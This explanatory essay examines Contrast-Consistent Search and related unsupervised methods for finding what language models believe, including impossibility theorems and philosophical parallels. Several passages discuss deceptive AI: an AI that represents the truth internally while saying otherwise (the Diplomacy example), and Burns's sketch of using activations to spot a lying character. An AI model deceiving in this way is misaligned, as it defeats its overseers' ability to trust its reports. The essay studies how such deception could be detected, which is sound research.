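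The inference from easy questions to hard ones still requires the model to represent both in the same way. Burns guesses that current models represent only something like "what a human would say is true", and that a separate representation of the model's own beliefs will appear only in more capable models. If so, the experiments on existing models could not have found the model's own beliefs. He also worries that a model could contain a great deal of knowledge that isn't connected to sentences. MuZero, a program that plays board games better than any human, presumably has excellent concepts for judging a position, but none of them are attached to words.

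He estimated about a 75 to 80 percent chance that future models will represent the truth of hard statements similarly to how current models represent the truth of easy ones. Most of that probability came from including the possibility that researchers could easily prompt or train a model to do this.

### Telling a few candidates apart

Burns doesn't expect CCS in its original form to find a very capable model's own view, because it might find "what a human would say" instead. He proposes finding all the truth-like features and then choosing between them.

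He expects a short list. A model might often benefit from working out whether a statement is true, or whether people would think so, but it would seldom benefit from working out whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the text was about him. To compile the list, a researcher would run the search once, then run it again for another feature that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the search found nothing new.

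If the list had two candidates, one bit of information would be enough to choose between them. Burns usually imagines needing one to three bits, enough for at most eight candidates, and says that even needing ten bits, enough for 1,024, would probably not change much. Some critics think the number of candidates could be astronomically larger.

He would use questions that are too hard for people to choose between the model's view and the human one. The table uses invented probabilities of "yes" to show how this might work.

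| Question | What the model holds true | What a human would say |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A question only the model can answer | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Is this program secure? (It has a flaw that reviewers missed.) | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The second row identifies the model's view, because only one of the candidates has a definite answer. The third row is less helpful, because both candidates are confident and we don't know which is right. When a reader objected that people are often confidently wrong, Burns replied that the researcher can pick test questions on which people are known to have no opinion.

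The list might also include a deceptive character, if the model represents what a badly behaved AI would say. Where that AI's view differs from the model's own, the imagined AI is lying. Burns guesses that a liar must keep track of its lies, so the activations behind the dishonest view should predict where the two views differ better than the activations behind the honest view do. He presents this as a very rough sketch.

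When more than one candidate meets the conditions, Burns looks for another condition, much as Lewis would have if he had found a second perfect interpretation of Karl. Burns does not make this comparison.

Two practical problems seem serious. First, people are mostly right on ordinary questions, so the model's view and the human view will give nearly the same answers. If "uncorrelated" refers to those answers, a search that finds one view first will rule out the other. The researcher would have to search on questions where the two views differ, and she may not know which those are. Second, the test in the second row relies on the probe's confidence, which was a poor guide when Fry and colleagues probed UnifiedQA.

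### Searching for a concept by its shape

*Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape*, written by Kaarel Hänni on behalf of a team of six, generalizes the method to relations other than negation that truth must satisfy, and to other concepts that a model might have. A concept's "shape" is the set of relations that its values must satisfy. The researcher writes these down and searches the model for a feature, or a group of features, that satisfies them.

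To turn a relation into something a computer can minimise, she rearranges it so that one side is zero and squares the other side. For negation, this gives the consistency loss. She does the same for every other relation and adds up the results, with weights λ for how much each one matters:

total loss = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

CCS is then the case with two relations, consistency and confidence. An ordinary labelled probe also fits the scheme, because each label is itself a relation, such as "the value for this sentence is 1". Hänni concludes that if a handful of relations are enough to find a concept, that concept must be very natural for the model, whereas a probe that needs thousands of labels could be building the concept from parts that the model never combined.

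The scheme makes it easy to demand more coherence than CCS does. A CCS probe can contradict itself across questions at no cost, like the one on which all mammals are warm-blooded but cats, though mammals, are not. Hänni would add a term for modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". A coherent thinker must reject at least one of P, "if P then Q" and not-Q, so the smallest of their values should be zero. If *t* is the value the feature gives to a sentence, this means:

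min[ t(P), t(if P then Q), 1 − t(Q) ] = 0

For the probe that is wrong about cats, all three values are 1, so the minimum is 1 and the new term penalises it heavily. Adding similar terms for the other rules of inference would bring the search much closer to what Davidson meant by coherence.

In ordinary English, "suppose P; then Q", "P and Q" and "P implies Q" can be difficult to tell apart, and nobody knows which of them a model takes a given sentence to express. Hänni therefore suggests starting with a restricted set of sentences, such as "and" and "or" statements about whether the height of a famous building lies between two numbers.

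Other concepts have characteristic structures too. In a model that simulates a physical system, a conserved quantity such as energy should stay constant over time but differ between randomly chosen states. A model's preferences should obey the axioms of decision theory, so the value it places on an even chance of two prizes should be halfway between the values it places on each prize. In the most optimistic case, Hänni would write down how beliefs and goals together lead to action and look for features with that relationship. Lewis's rationalization principle connected Karl's beliefs, desires and behaviour in much the same way.

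Hänni compares the approach to Ramsification, a technique named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. For example, a small theory might consist of the claims that electrons have charge, that things with charge tickle you, and that electrons cause lightning. Someone who has never heard the words "electron" and "charge" can define them as whatever makes these claims as true as possible. But some contrived pair of meanings will probably do this very well. Hänni therefore proposes considering only the features that a network has learned because they were useful, which should exclude most of the contrived ones. For a similar reason, Lewis preferred interpretations that use natural properties.

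Hänni also suggests that CCS looks for whatever fits together in the way the coherence theory of truth requires. That theory counts a statement as true if it belongs to a coherent system of statements, whereas the correspondence theory counts it as true if it matches the facts. On this view, adding a few labelled examples, such as "2 + 2 = 4", would bring in constraints from the correspondence theory. These theories are about what truth is, while Davidson's two principles are about how to interpret a speaker, but both pairs separate coherence from a connection to the world.

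Whatever the loss function, a researcher who specifies too many relations may be looking for a concept that the model doesn't have, because she has built her own assumptions into it. If she specifies too few, other features will also satisfy them. The search works only if the concept she wants is roughly the most natural thing in the model that satisfies her relations. Hänni advises her to try to think of something more natural that also satisfies them, and to add a relation that excludes it.

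This is hard to do for preferences. The halfway rule holds for the average of any quantity, so a feature that tracked expected money would pass even if the model had no preference for money. The problem is milder for degrees of belief. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2, a probe that turned these into 0.9 and 0.1 would be just as consistent and would score better on the CCS confidence term. Hänni's team had not yet run the experiments that the framework suggests, and warned that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

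### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all small by today's standards, and ten datasets. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one text supports another, which ending suits a story, yes-no questions and common sense.

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two other methods. The zero-shot method takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models often assign one answer a higher probability whatever the question, so they also calibrated this method by moving the threshold until it chose each answer half the time, which raised its mean accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 percent. They also compared CCS with an ordinary probe trained on labelled data, whose accuracy they treated as a ceiling.

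| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The mean excludes T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the questions, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

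It is remarkable that this works at all, since the probe never sees a correct answer or a reply from the model. But the average gain is only four points, which *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, an early critique, considers too small for a headline result. The gain is also uneven, since T5 gained 12.7 points and the other four models gained less than 2 on average. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the labelled probe, but that gap is hard to interpret because a probe trained on labels also learns what counted as a correct answer in each dataset.

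The scoring also favoured CCS, because it took the better of the two ends on each test set. CCS scored about 62 percent on RoBERTa and GPT-J, slightly less than random directions scored in Fry and colleagues' tests. Fry and colleagues used their own models and datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that CCS found much in those two models. The results for DeBERTa, T5 and UnifiedQA are much harder to dismiss.

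CCS could be accurate just by finding the answer the model would give. To test this, Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer wrongly while still encoding the right answer. They began each prompt with a series of absurd answers, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that the square root of banana is 42, hoping the model would imitate them. In UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

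This result best fits Burns's argument, but it comes from one model. The prefix had little effect on the others, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose by about three points. DeBERTa lost three points under CCS and less than one under zero-shot. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect on UnifiedQA as the absurd one, so the prefix may have lowered the model's accuracy because the text was unusual, not because the model imitated the errors.

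The results also depended on where they read the activations. The figures for UnifiedQA come from its encoder, which processes the text. When they applied CCS to the decoder, which generates the reply, accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers fell. For both T5 and UnifiedQA, the middle of the network gave better results than the end. This suggests that information about the right answer can remain in one part of a model while being lost in another, as we should expect if a model can encode something that it doesn't output.

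Burns and colleagues also designed a test to make the model's output almost useless. They took a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in blanks, gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks to fill, and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text instead of at the end. The best answers they could extract from its output were right 71.6 percent of the time, while CCS was right 93.7 percent of the time. This is a large gap, although sentiment is easy to classify.

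Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS finds the same thing in different tasks. They trained it on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different pairs of answers. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They concluded that models may have a general representation related to truth. A probe that had only learned to recognize the language of satisfied customers would be unlikely to do so well on questions of common sense.

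The transfer is less complete than it sounds, because the researchers recomputed the means for every new dataset and again counted whichever end of the direction gave the higher accuracy as "true". A direction that sorted reviews correctly and got every story ending backwards would have scored perfectly on both. In the story task, the "true" ending is also the one that fits best, and language models already predict what fits. A general sense of what fits could therefore explain much of the transfer.

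None of the experiments involved a model that was trying to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players can gain by lying to one another. The AI might represent the truth internally while saying something else, and CCS might detect this, but Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable test at the time.

Alignment researchers received the paper with great enthusiasm, but some later felt that the field had badly overrated its results. One reviewer had expected the method to fail and was pleasantly surprised, but came to think that plain CCS was not an especially promising way to find out what a model knows. The reviewer still valued the evidence that some truth-like feature is easy to find in many simple datasets, and encouraged more work on unsupervised methods. Others agreed that the paper's ideas had held up better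 than its numerical results.

### When coherence leads to the right answers

Later methods give the view more support than CCS did. Internal coherence maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for a set of consistent answers in which the model can predict each answer from the others. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and several other methods have matched the accuracy of models trained on correct labels, using only unlabelled questions and a model with no special training for the task.

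*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* also offers a theory of why these methods succeed. Coherence here means how probable the model finds its answers taken together, which is broader than consistency between a statement and its negation. A model can usually fit a small set of labels in many ways, most of which will fail on new questions. Choosing the most coherent way keeps the answers close to what the model learned in its original training. The paper's central theorem is that this works when the original model already closely approximates the process that produces the correct answers.

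That condition is a form of correspondence, in the sense used in the principle of charity, applied to the model instead of a speaker. Coherence can then correct scattered mistakes by bringing them into line with everything else. But if the model were systematically wrong about a subject, the most coherent answers could also be wrong.

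## The case that coherence fits any feature equally well

Burns expects a model to contain only a few truth-like features, so that a researcher could list them and identify the model's own view with one to three bits of extra information. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the CCS loss does not limit the list to a few features. Their two theorems show that a probe can give any answers to a set of yes-no questions and still have as low a loss as a probe for truth.

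### Every set of answers has a perfect probe

A labelling assigns "yes" or "no" to each question. The assignment might depend on the facts, the length of the question or a coin toss. The first theorem is that for every labelling, there is a probe with zero loss whose final answers match it exactly.

The proof consists of writing down the probe. Let *h* be 1 for a question labelled "yes" and 0 for a question labelled "no". The probe gives *h* to the "Yes" text and 1 − *h* to the "No" text:

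p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

prediction = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Three questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 labellings, and each has a perfect probe.

| Are cats mammals? | Is 22 + 59 = 237? | Is the Pacific larger than the Atlantic? | What the answers could be tracking | CCS loss |
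|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing (always "yes") | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | The question mentions no ocean | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | The truth | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | The question mentions an animal | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | The question mentions no animal | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | The question contains numerals | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | The question mentions an ocean | 0 |
| No | No | No | Nothing (always "no") | 0 |

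"Mentions an animal" passes even though both halves of the pair about cats mention one, because the probe in the theorem also uses the last word. The probe gives a high probability to a text in which "Yes" follows a question about an animal or "No" follows any other question, as if the last word answered "Does this question mention an animal?"

This combined property belongs to one half of each pair, and to different halves for different questions. Any yes-no property of the questions, combined with the last word in this way, produces the same pattern, which had seemed peculiar to truth. Truth is one such combination, since a text is true if "Yes" follows a question whose right answer is yes, or "No" follows one whose right answer is no. A model may represent few of these combinations, but the loss does not distinguish between them.

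There are 2^N ways to label N questions, so choosing one labelling takes N bits. Burns thought that needing ten bits would probably not change much, but Burns and colleagues typically trained on 600 questions, for which the choice would take 600 bits.

### Reversing the answers one question at a time

The probes in the first theorem output exactly 0 or 1, which a real CCS probe never does, because σ(z) always lies strictly between them. The second theorem applies to imperfect probes too. Given any probe and any labelling, we can change the probe's outputs on some of the questions so that its answers match the labelling and its loss stays the same.

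For this to hold exactly, the loss needs a small correction. The original confidence term counts only closeness to 0, which is why a probe with a constant output does best at 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this bias, so they count closeness to either end:

symmetrised confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

A constant probe now does equally well at 0.4 and 0.6.

To prove the theorem, leave the probe alone on every question where it already gives the wanted answer. On every other question, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This has three effects:

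- The consistency loss stays the same. The sum of the two probabilities used to differ from 1 by p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. It now differs by (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1, which is the same amount with the opposite sign, and squaring removes the sign.
- The symmetrised confidence loss stays the same, because it takes the smallest of the same four numbers in a different order.
- The averaged prediction changes from P to 1 − P, so the answer is reversed. (A prediction of exactly 0.5 would stay where it is.)

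The pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 shows all three.

| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Symmetrised confidence loss | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 (yes) |
| After | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 (no) |

The "Evet" problem involved reversing all of a probe's answers at once. The theorem is much stronger because it lets us reverse each answer separately, as if the linguist could decide that "Evet" means yes when the native talks about rabbits and no when he talks about owls.

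No sensible interpreter would do this, and Lewis's generativity principle, which requires the rules of meaning to be simple, would rule it out. The nearest equivalent in CCS is the requirement that a single direction *w* work for every question, but the theorems don't include it.

### What a linear probe can fit

A defender of CCS can reply that the theorems are about probes nobody uses, because a CCS probe is linear and can only detect properties that the model represents along some direction in its activations. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their theorems show only that the arbitrary probes exist. Training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them.

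However, a linear probe can express almost every labelling of a small set of questions. The argument is not in their paper, but it relies only on elementary algebra and the way CCS prepares the activations.

Write uᵢ for the activations of the "Yes" text of question *i* after subtraction, and vᵢ for those of the "No" text. Subtracting each half's mean makes each half add up to zero:

u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N = 0 and v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N = 0

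The other *u*'s therefore determine the last *u*, and the other *v*'s determine the last *v*. That leaves 2N − 2 vectors. Suppose none of these is a linear combination of the others, which requires the activations to have at least 2N − 2 dimensions.

When vectors are independent in this way, we can find a direction *w* that produces any scores we choose for them. The scores of the two remaining vectors are then fixed, because the scores in each half must sum to zero. So we can choose the scores of all 2N texts freely, as long as they sum to zero across the "Yes" texts and across the "No" texts.

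Now take a labelling with *k* questions labelled "yes" and N − k labelled "no", where neither group is empty. Choose a large number M and set the scores as follows:

- If the question is labelled "yes", its "Yes" text gets M / k.
- If the question is labelled "no", its "Yes" text gets −M / (N − k).
- Every "No" text gets the opposite of its partner's score.

The "Yes" scores add up to M − M = 0, and so do the "No" scores, so the direction exists. With *b* set to 0, the two halves of each pair have opposite scores, so the consistency loss is exactly zero. As M grows, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the confidence loss shrinks towards zero.

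With M = 10, the labelling "mentions an animal" in the table of eight gives the three "Yes" texts scores of 10, −5 and −5. The average loss is about 0.00003, and four dimensions are enough.

The probe can produce every labelling except "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. To answer "yes" to everything, it would have to score every "Yes" text higher than the matching "No" text, so the "Yes" scores would have a higher total. But subtracting the means makes both totals zero before the constant *b* is added, and *b* adds the same amount to each. "No" to everything fails for the same reason. Subtracting the means therefore does what Burns and colleagues intended, but it rules out only two of the 2^N labellings.

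The guarantee holds only if the model has enough dimensions for the number of questions. Fitting 600 questions this way takes 1,198 dimensions. The guarantee covers at most 501 questions for a model with 1,000 dimensions, and at most 5,001 for one with 10,000.

When the number of questions is far beyond the limit, a linear probe can produce only a tiny share of the possible labellings. In two dimensions, for example, each *w* is an arrow on a flat page. Each question draws a line through the centre that separates the arrows giving "yes" from those giving "no". A hundred such lines cut the page into at most 200 sectors, so the probe can produce at most 200 of about 10³⁰ possible labellings. More dimensions allow many more, but for any fixed number of dimensions the share still approaches zero as questions are added.

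A low loss on far more pairs than there are dimensions means that the activations contain something with the right pattern. A low loss on only a few hundred pairs is almost no evidence of this, but the researcher can still check the loss on held-out pairs, which takes no labels. A direction that merely fitted the training pairs would usually have a high loss on the held-out pairs.

The theorems do not fully explain CCS's results. On DeBERTa, T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS answered new questions far more accurately than an arbitrary labelling would have, so in those models it had found something general that agreed with the truth on the test questions, not noise. The theorems do remove the original explanation for this agreement.

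Farquhar and colleagues attribute the choice of feature to inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when many fit equally well. These can depend on the wording of the prompt, the training algorithm and the model. For example, a linear probe might need enormous weights to express an odd labelling, because it would have to pick up tiny variations in the activations, and training that starts from small weights may never reach them. They expect training to find the most prominent feature, which in their experiments was sometimes an irrelevant word at the end of the prompt or the opinion of a character called Alice. That feature could also be truth, but the claim that it will be is an empirical one about models and training, and the logic of negation does not support it.

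### Which other properties are consistent?

Arbitrary labellings illustrate the theorems, but there is no obvious reason for a language model to represent most of them. Researchers should worry about properties that resemble truth and would be useful to a model. Levinstein and Herrmann, the two philosophers who later proposed standards for belief in language models, had already argued that coherence cannot exclude such properties.

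Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, start from a rule of probability. For any proposition A, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. Let A be "x is true and commonly believed". Its negation is "x is false or not commonly believed", so:

Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

The same holds if we replace "and" with "or" in A, or "commonly believed" with any other property. They add that checking all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

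The equation is correct, but CCS tests something slightly different. The second half of a contrast pair is the negation of x, not the negation of "x is true and commonly believed". The difference matters when common opinion is wrong. For instance, Antarctica is the largest desert in the world, but suppose most people would say it isn't, because they think of the Sahara.

| Property the probe detects | "Antarctica is the largest desert" | "Antarctica is not the largest desert" | Consistency loss |
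|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commonly believed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that applied either of the mixed properties to both sentences would have a high loss on this pair. The first theorem still supplies a perfect probe with the same answers, but that probe would have to use a different rule for negated sentences. "Commonly believed", which Levinstein and Herrmann also list, satisfies the condition without a separate rule. So their argument is weaker than it looks for hybrids of truth and something else, but strong for complete points of view. The opinions of most people, of a scientific community or of one consistent person fit the condition as well as the facts do, provided those people have an opinion on every question in the set.

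### A low loss with accuracy near chance

Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters. Each contrast pair was a plain sentence about science or companies and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They subtracted the means and rescaled the activations as Burns and colleagues had, then trained probes on three late layers. Each probe in the table was a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

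| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, affirmative sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are close to perfect, but the accuracies are close to 50 percent, which is the lowest possible score because whichever end of the probe gives the higher accuracy is counted as "true". In two of the layers, the probe had learned to recognise negation and gave nearly every affirmative sentence a probability near 1. In the third, it had found some other consistent property unrelated to truth.

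Subtracting the means was supposed to prevent the first of these failures, but it does so only for linear probes, because a curved boundary can still separate two groups with the same mean. Levinstein and Herrmann's shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, also gives results for linear probes, which had losses between 0.002 and 0.004 and accuracies between 53 and 56 percent.

A linear probe cannot have got those losses by calling every affirmative sentence true, because that is one of the two labellings that subtraction removes. The capacity argument probably explains them. The company dataset had 550 negated sentences, and 550 pairs need only 1,098 dimensions. A model of this size computes several thousand numbers for every token, so a probe could fit almost any labelling.

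The experiment is less conclusive about whether CCS could find truth when a model clearly encodes it. Burns and colleagues assumed that a probe trained with labels would do well on the same activations. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained such probes. On unfamiliar subjects, these were right about 81 to 83 percent of the time for affirmative scientific statements, but only 37 to 41 percent of the time for negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Even when the training data included the affirmative versions of those statements and negated sentences about companies, the probes reached only 53 to 60 percent. Perhaps these layers of LLaMA 30b hardly encode the truth of negated sentences in a form that a probe can use, in which case no method could have passed the test.

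Those figures are also slight evidence in favour of coherence. The labelled probes had learned something that tracked truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. A consistency condition tests for this mistake, so it can reveal a bad probe, even though passing the test doesn't prove that a probe is good.

But a researcher without labels would see only a loss of 0.003, not these accuracies, and might well conclude that the search had succeeded.

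### Russell's novelist

In *What Is Truth?*, Bertrand Russell raised a similar objection to the view that truth consists in coherence. He argued that there may be more than one coherent body of beliefs. A novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but differs from what happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* dates the objection to 1907 and illustrates it with Jane Austen. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" and "Jane Austen died in her bed" cohere with different sets of propositions. Choosing the larger or simpler set does not help, because two sets could be equally large and equally simple. We want to say that only the second set matches the facts, but a coherence theorist cannot appeal to that match without giving up the theory.

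The standard reply is that truth is coherence with a set of propositions that people actually believe, and nobody believes the story about the hanging. Ralph Walker later asked what makes it true that people believe one set rather than another. If this is simply a fact about people, the theory seems to rely on correspondence. If it is true because it coheres with further beliefs, an invented story can include those too, such as the statement that everyone believes Austen was hanged. Defenders answer that they can accept that people hold certain beliefs and still explain the truth of every proposition, including those about belief, by coherence.

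Someone using CCS cannot give the reply, because she would have to pick out the set of answers that the model actually holds true, which is what she is trying to discover. Burns and Hänni offer something similar when they restrict the search to features that a network has learned because they were useful. Why the network learned a feature is a fact about the network, not about how well the answers fit together, so Walker's question applies to them in a practical form. The researcher needs evidence, other than coherence, that a feature is the one the model relies on as its own view.

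Russell's rival sets of beliefs are also more consistent than the labellings in the theorems. Most arbitrary labellings of a varied set of questions would contradict themselves somewhere, so a condition linking different questions, such as Hänni's loss term for modus ponens, would rule them out. It would not rule out the novelist's invented past, which is consistent throughout.

### The same gap in learning from images

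Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to one about images. A picture of an object might depend on a few separate factors, such as the object's size and position. Researchers had hoped that a network could recover such factors from many pictures without labels for size or position. They call a network's representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of the numbers that the network computes.

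Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. Their theorem assumes at least two factors that vary independently. There are then infinitely many ways to scramble them into new factors with exactly the same distribution, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

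Two factors with standard normal distributions make this concrete. Let z₁ be the size and z₂ the position, each measured from its average, and define:

a = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and b = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The new numbers *a* and *b* are also independent and have standard normal distributions, and changing only the size changes both of them. Describing every picture by *a* and *b* predicts exactly the same collection of pictures as describing it by size and position, so no number of unlabelled pictures could show which description is the natural one. A method that succeeds on one description must therefore fail on the other.

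The two impossibility results have the same form. In each, many candidates satisfy everything that the unlabelled data can test, and nearly all of them would seem perverse to a person who knows what she is looking for. Locatello and colleagues conclude that any success must come from biases in the methods and the data, and that researchers should state these biases openly. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless, since real pictures have structure and a method might happen to favour the factors we want.

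Locatello and colleagues then looked for helpful biases by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but they found no way to tell which ones without labels. This is the more worrying result for anyone using CCS, who has to choose between directions if separate runs find different ones. Burns and colleagues picked the run with the lowest loss.

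The analogy is limited because training has already organised a language model's activations for a purpose, unlike a set of unlabelled data, and Burns's argument is about what that training produces. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by Locatello's group, allows that an image model might naturally learn the true factors rather than the scrambled ones. Both theorems leave open whether language models do the same for truth.

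### How pessimistic are the critics?

Five of the six researchers who published the CCS theorems polled themselves on what to expect from the method. They were enthusiastic at first and had spent a long time trying to use it to detect deception, by comparing what a model stated with what CCS found. They ended up more than 95 percent confident that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out a strategy for aligning AI systems. They were 70 percent confident of the same for the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

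The gap between the two numbers is reasonable. Their theorems concern one loss function, and other conditions could exclude many of the labellings it allows. Their doubts about the wider class rest on the conjecture that a capable model will represent the views of many other agents in much the same way as its own. They tried to show CCS finding another agent's beliefs, using statements that implied a political position, but mostly got inconsistent, inaccurate probes. They said these results had lowered their confidence, but four of them were still about 90 to 95 percent confident that the idea behind the experiment was right, and the fifth was 75 percent confident.

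They also think that the burden of proof lies with supporters of CCS, who have not shown why a linear probe should find what a model knows rather than one of many other things. They question the assumption of coherence itself. Computing probabilities that fit together across many statements is very hard, even approximately, so they suspect it would be easier to build a dangerously capable AI than one whose probabilities were mostly coherent. If so, a search for perfectly coherent opinions might miss the model's real ones.

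The 70 percent estimate predates internal coherence maximization and the other methods that have matched training on correct labels. Those successes count against the estimate, but they were on tasks where people could check the answers. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with difficulties they expect on tasks beyond human supervision, and no technique they tried reliably handled all of these difficulties.

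## The case that coherence must be joined to other tests of belief

Farquhar and colleagues' theorems show that a researcher can't recognise a model's beliefs by their coherence alone. Coherence still matters, because a feature that classifies both a statement and its denial as true is a poor candidate for belief. A middle view between Burns and his critics is that coherence is necessary evidence of belief, but researchers must use other tests to choose among the coherent candidates.

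Davidson and Lewis treated human speakers this way. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, finds three constraints scattered through Davidson's work: a person's beliefs must cohere, the interpreter must be charitable, and what the beliefs are about must depend on a world the two share. Sumpter writes about statistics, but he observes that economists and AI researchers usually define a rational agent by coherence alone. CCS likewise identifies beliefs by coherence alone.

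### What Davidson, Lewis and Grandy added

Correspondence, the half of charity that requires beliefs to be mostly true, would rule out many of the labellings in the theorems. Suppose the researcher knows the answers to 20 of her 600 questions. A labelling chosen by coin tosses has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right. But 2^580 of the 2^600 possible labellings get them right, and these include every possible combination of answers to the other 580 questions.

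Correspondence also assumes that the interpreter can tell what a belief is about. When the native says "Gavagai", a rabbit has caused his remark, but so have the light from the rabbit and the image on his retina. Davidson answered this problem with triangulation, in which the linguist and the native both see the rabbit and notice each other's reactions to it. The nearest cause that their reactions share is the rabbit, so triangulation excludes interpretations on which the native is always talking about his own nerve endings.

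Davidson also argued that triangulation is necessary for having beliefs at all. As Ludwig reconstructs the argument, a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of error, and that concept has a use only among creatures that interpret one another. Ludwig doubts the second step, because a solitary creature could also use the concept to correct its own past beliefs. We can accept triangulation as a way to find out what beliefs are about without making it a condition for having them.

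Triangulation is awkward to apply to a model that only reads text. The researcher and the model both respond to the sentence "A rabbit ran past", so the shared cause of their responses may be the sentence instead of the rabbit. The Othello network is a better case. It received only lists of moves, but its activations tracked the same pieces on the same squares that the researchers could see on the board.

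Lewis's constraints take into account the subject's behavior and the rest of his language. The rationalization principle would rule out a coherent feature that had no effect on the model's behavior. The triangle principle could provide an easy test that needs no labels, since a feature that encodes belief should have the same value for "Cats are mammals" and its French translation. The truthfulness principle is hard to apply to language models, because a model that continues novels and advertisements is not following a convention of writing only what is true.

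In 1973, the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different correction to charity, the principle of humanity. Under this principle, an interpreter attributes to a speaker the beliefs and desires she would have in his circumstances, including mistaken beliefs. Suppose the speaker sees a lifelike wooden rabbit in the grass and says "Gavagai". An interpreter determined to make him right could decide that the word means "rabbit or wooden rabbit". An interpreter following Grandy's principle decides that it means "rabbit" and that the decoy has fooled him, as it would have fooled her.

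Judging candidates by how well an interpreter can imagine making their errors is a clear improvement when she is interpreting people, but with language models it could favour the wrong candidate. Burns worries that the search could find a feature that represents "what a human would say is true" instead of what the model believes. The errors in that feature would be exactly the ones a human interpreter finds natural, so she might prefer it to the model's own view.

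### Information and use

Chalmers sorts the tests for what an internal state represents into two kinds. The first kind concerns information, or what the state correlates with. For example, certain neurons represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. The second kind concerns use, or what the state causes. If amplifying a state makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence that the state represents cats.

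According to Chalmers, neither information nor use is enough by itself. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves several interpretations open, so theories of mental content increasingly appeal to both.

Methods for studying networks have the same two weaknesses. An ordinary probe relies on information, and correlations are easy to find. Causal tracing, which finds the activations that make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", relies almost wholly on use. When researchers edited the part of a model that causal tracing identified, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. But when they gave the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed some of the model's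 behaviour, but nothing as general as a belief about where the tower is.

CCS uses neither kind of evidence to choose its direction, only the relation between the activations for two texts.

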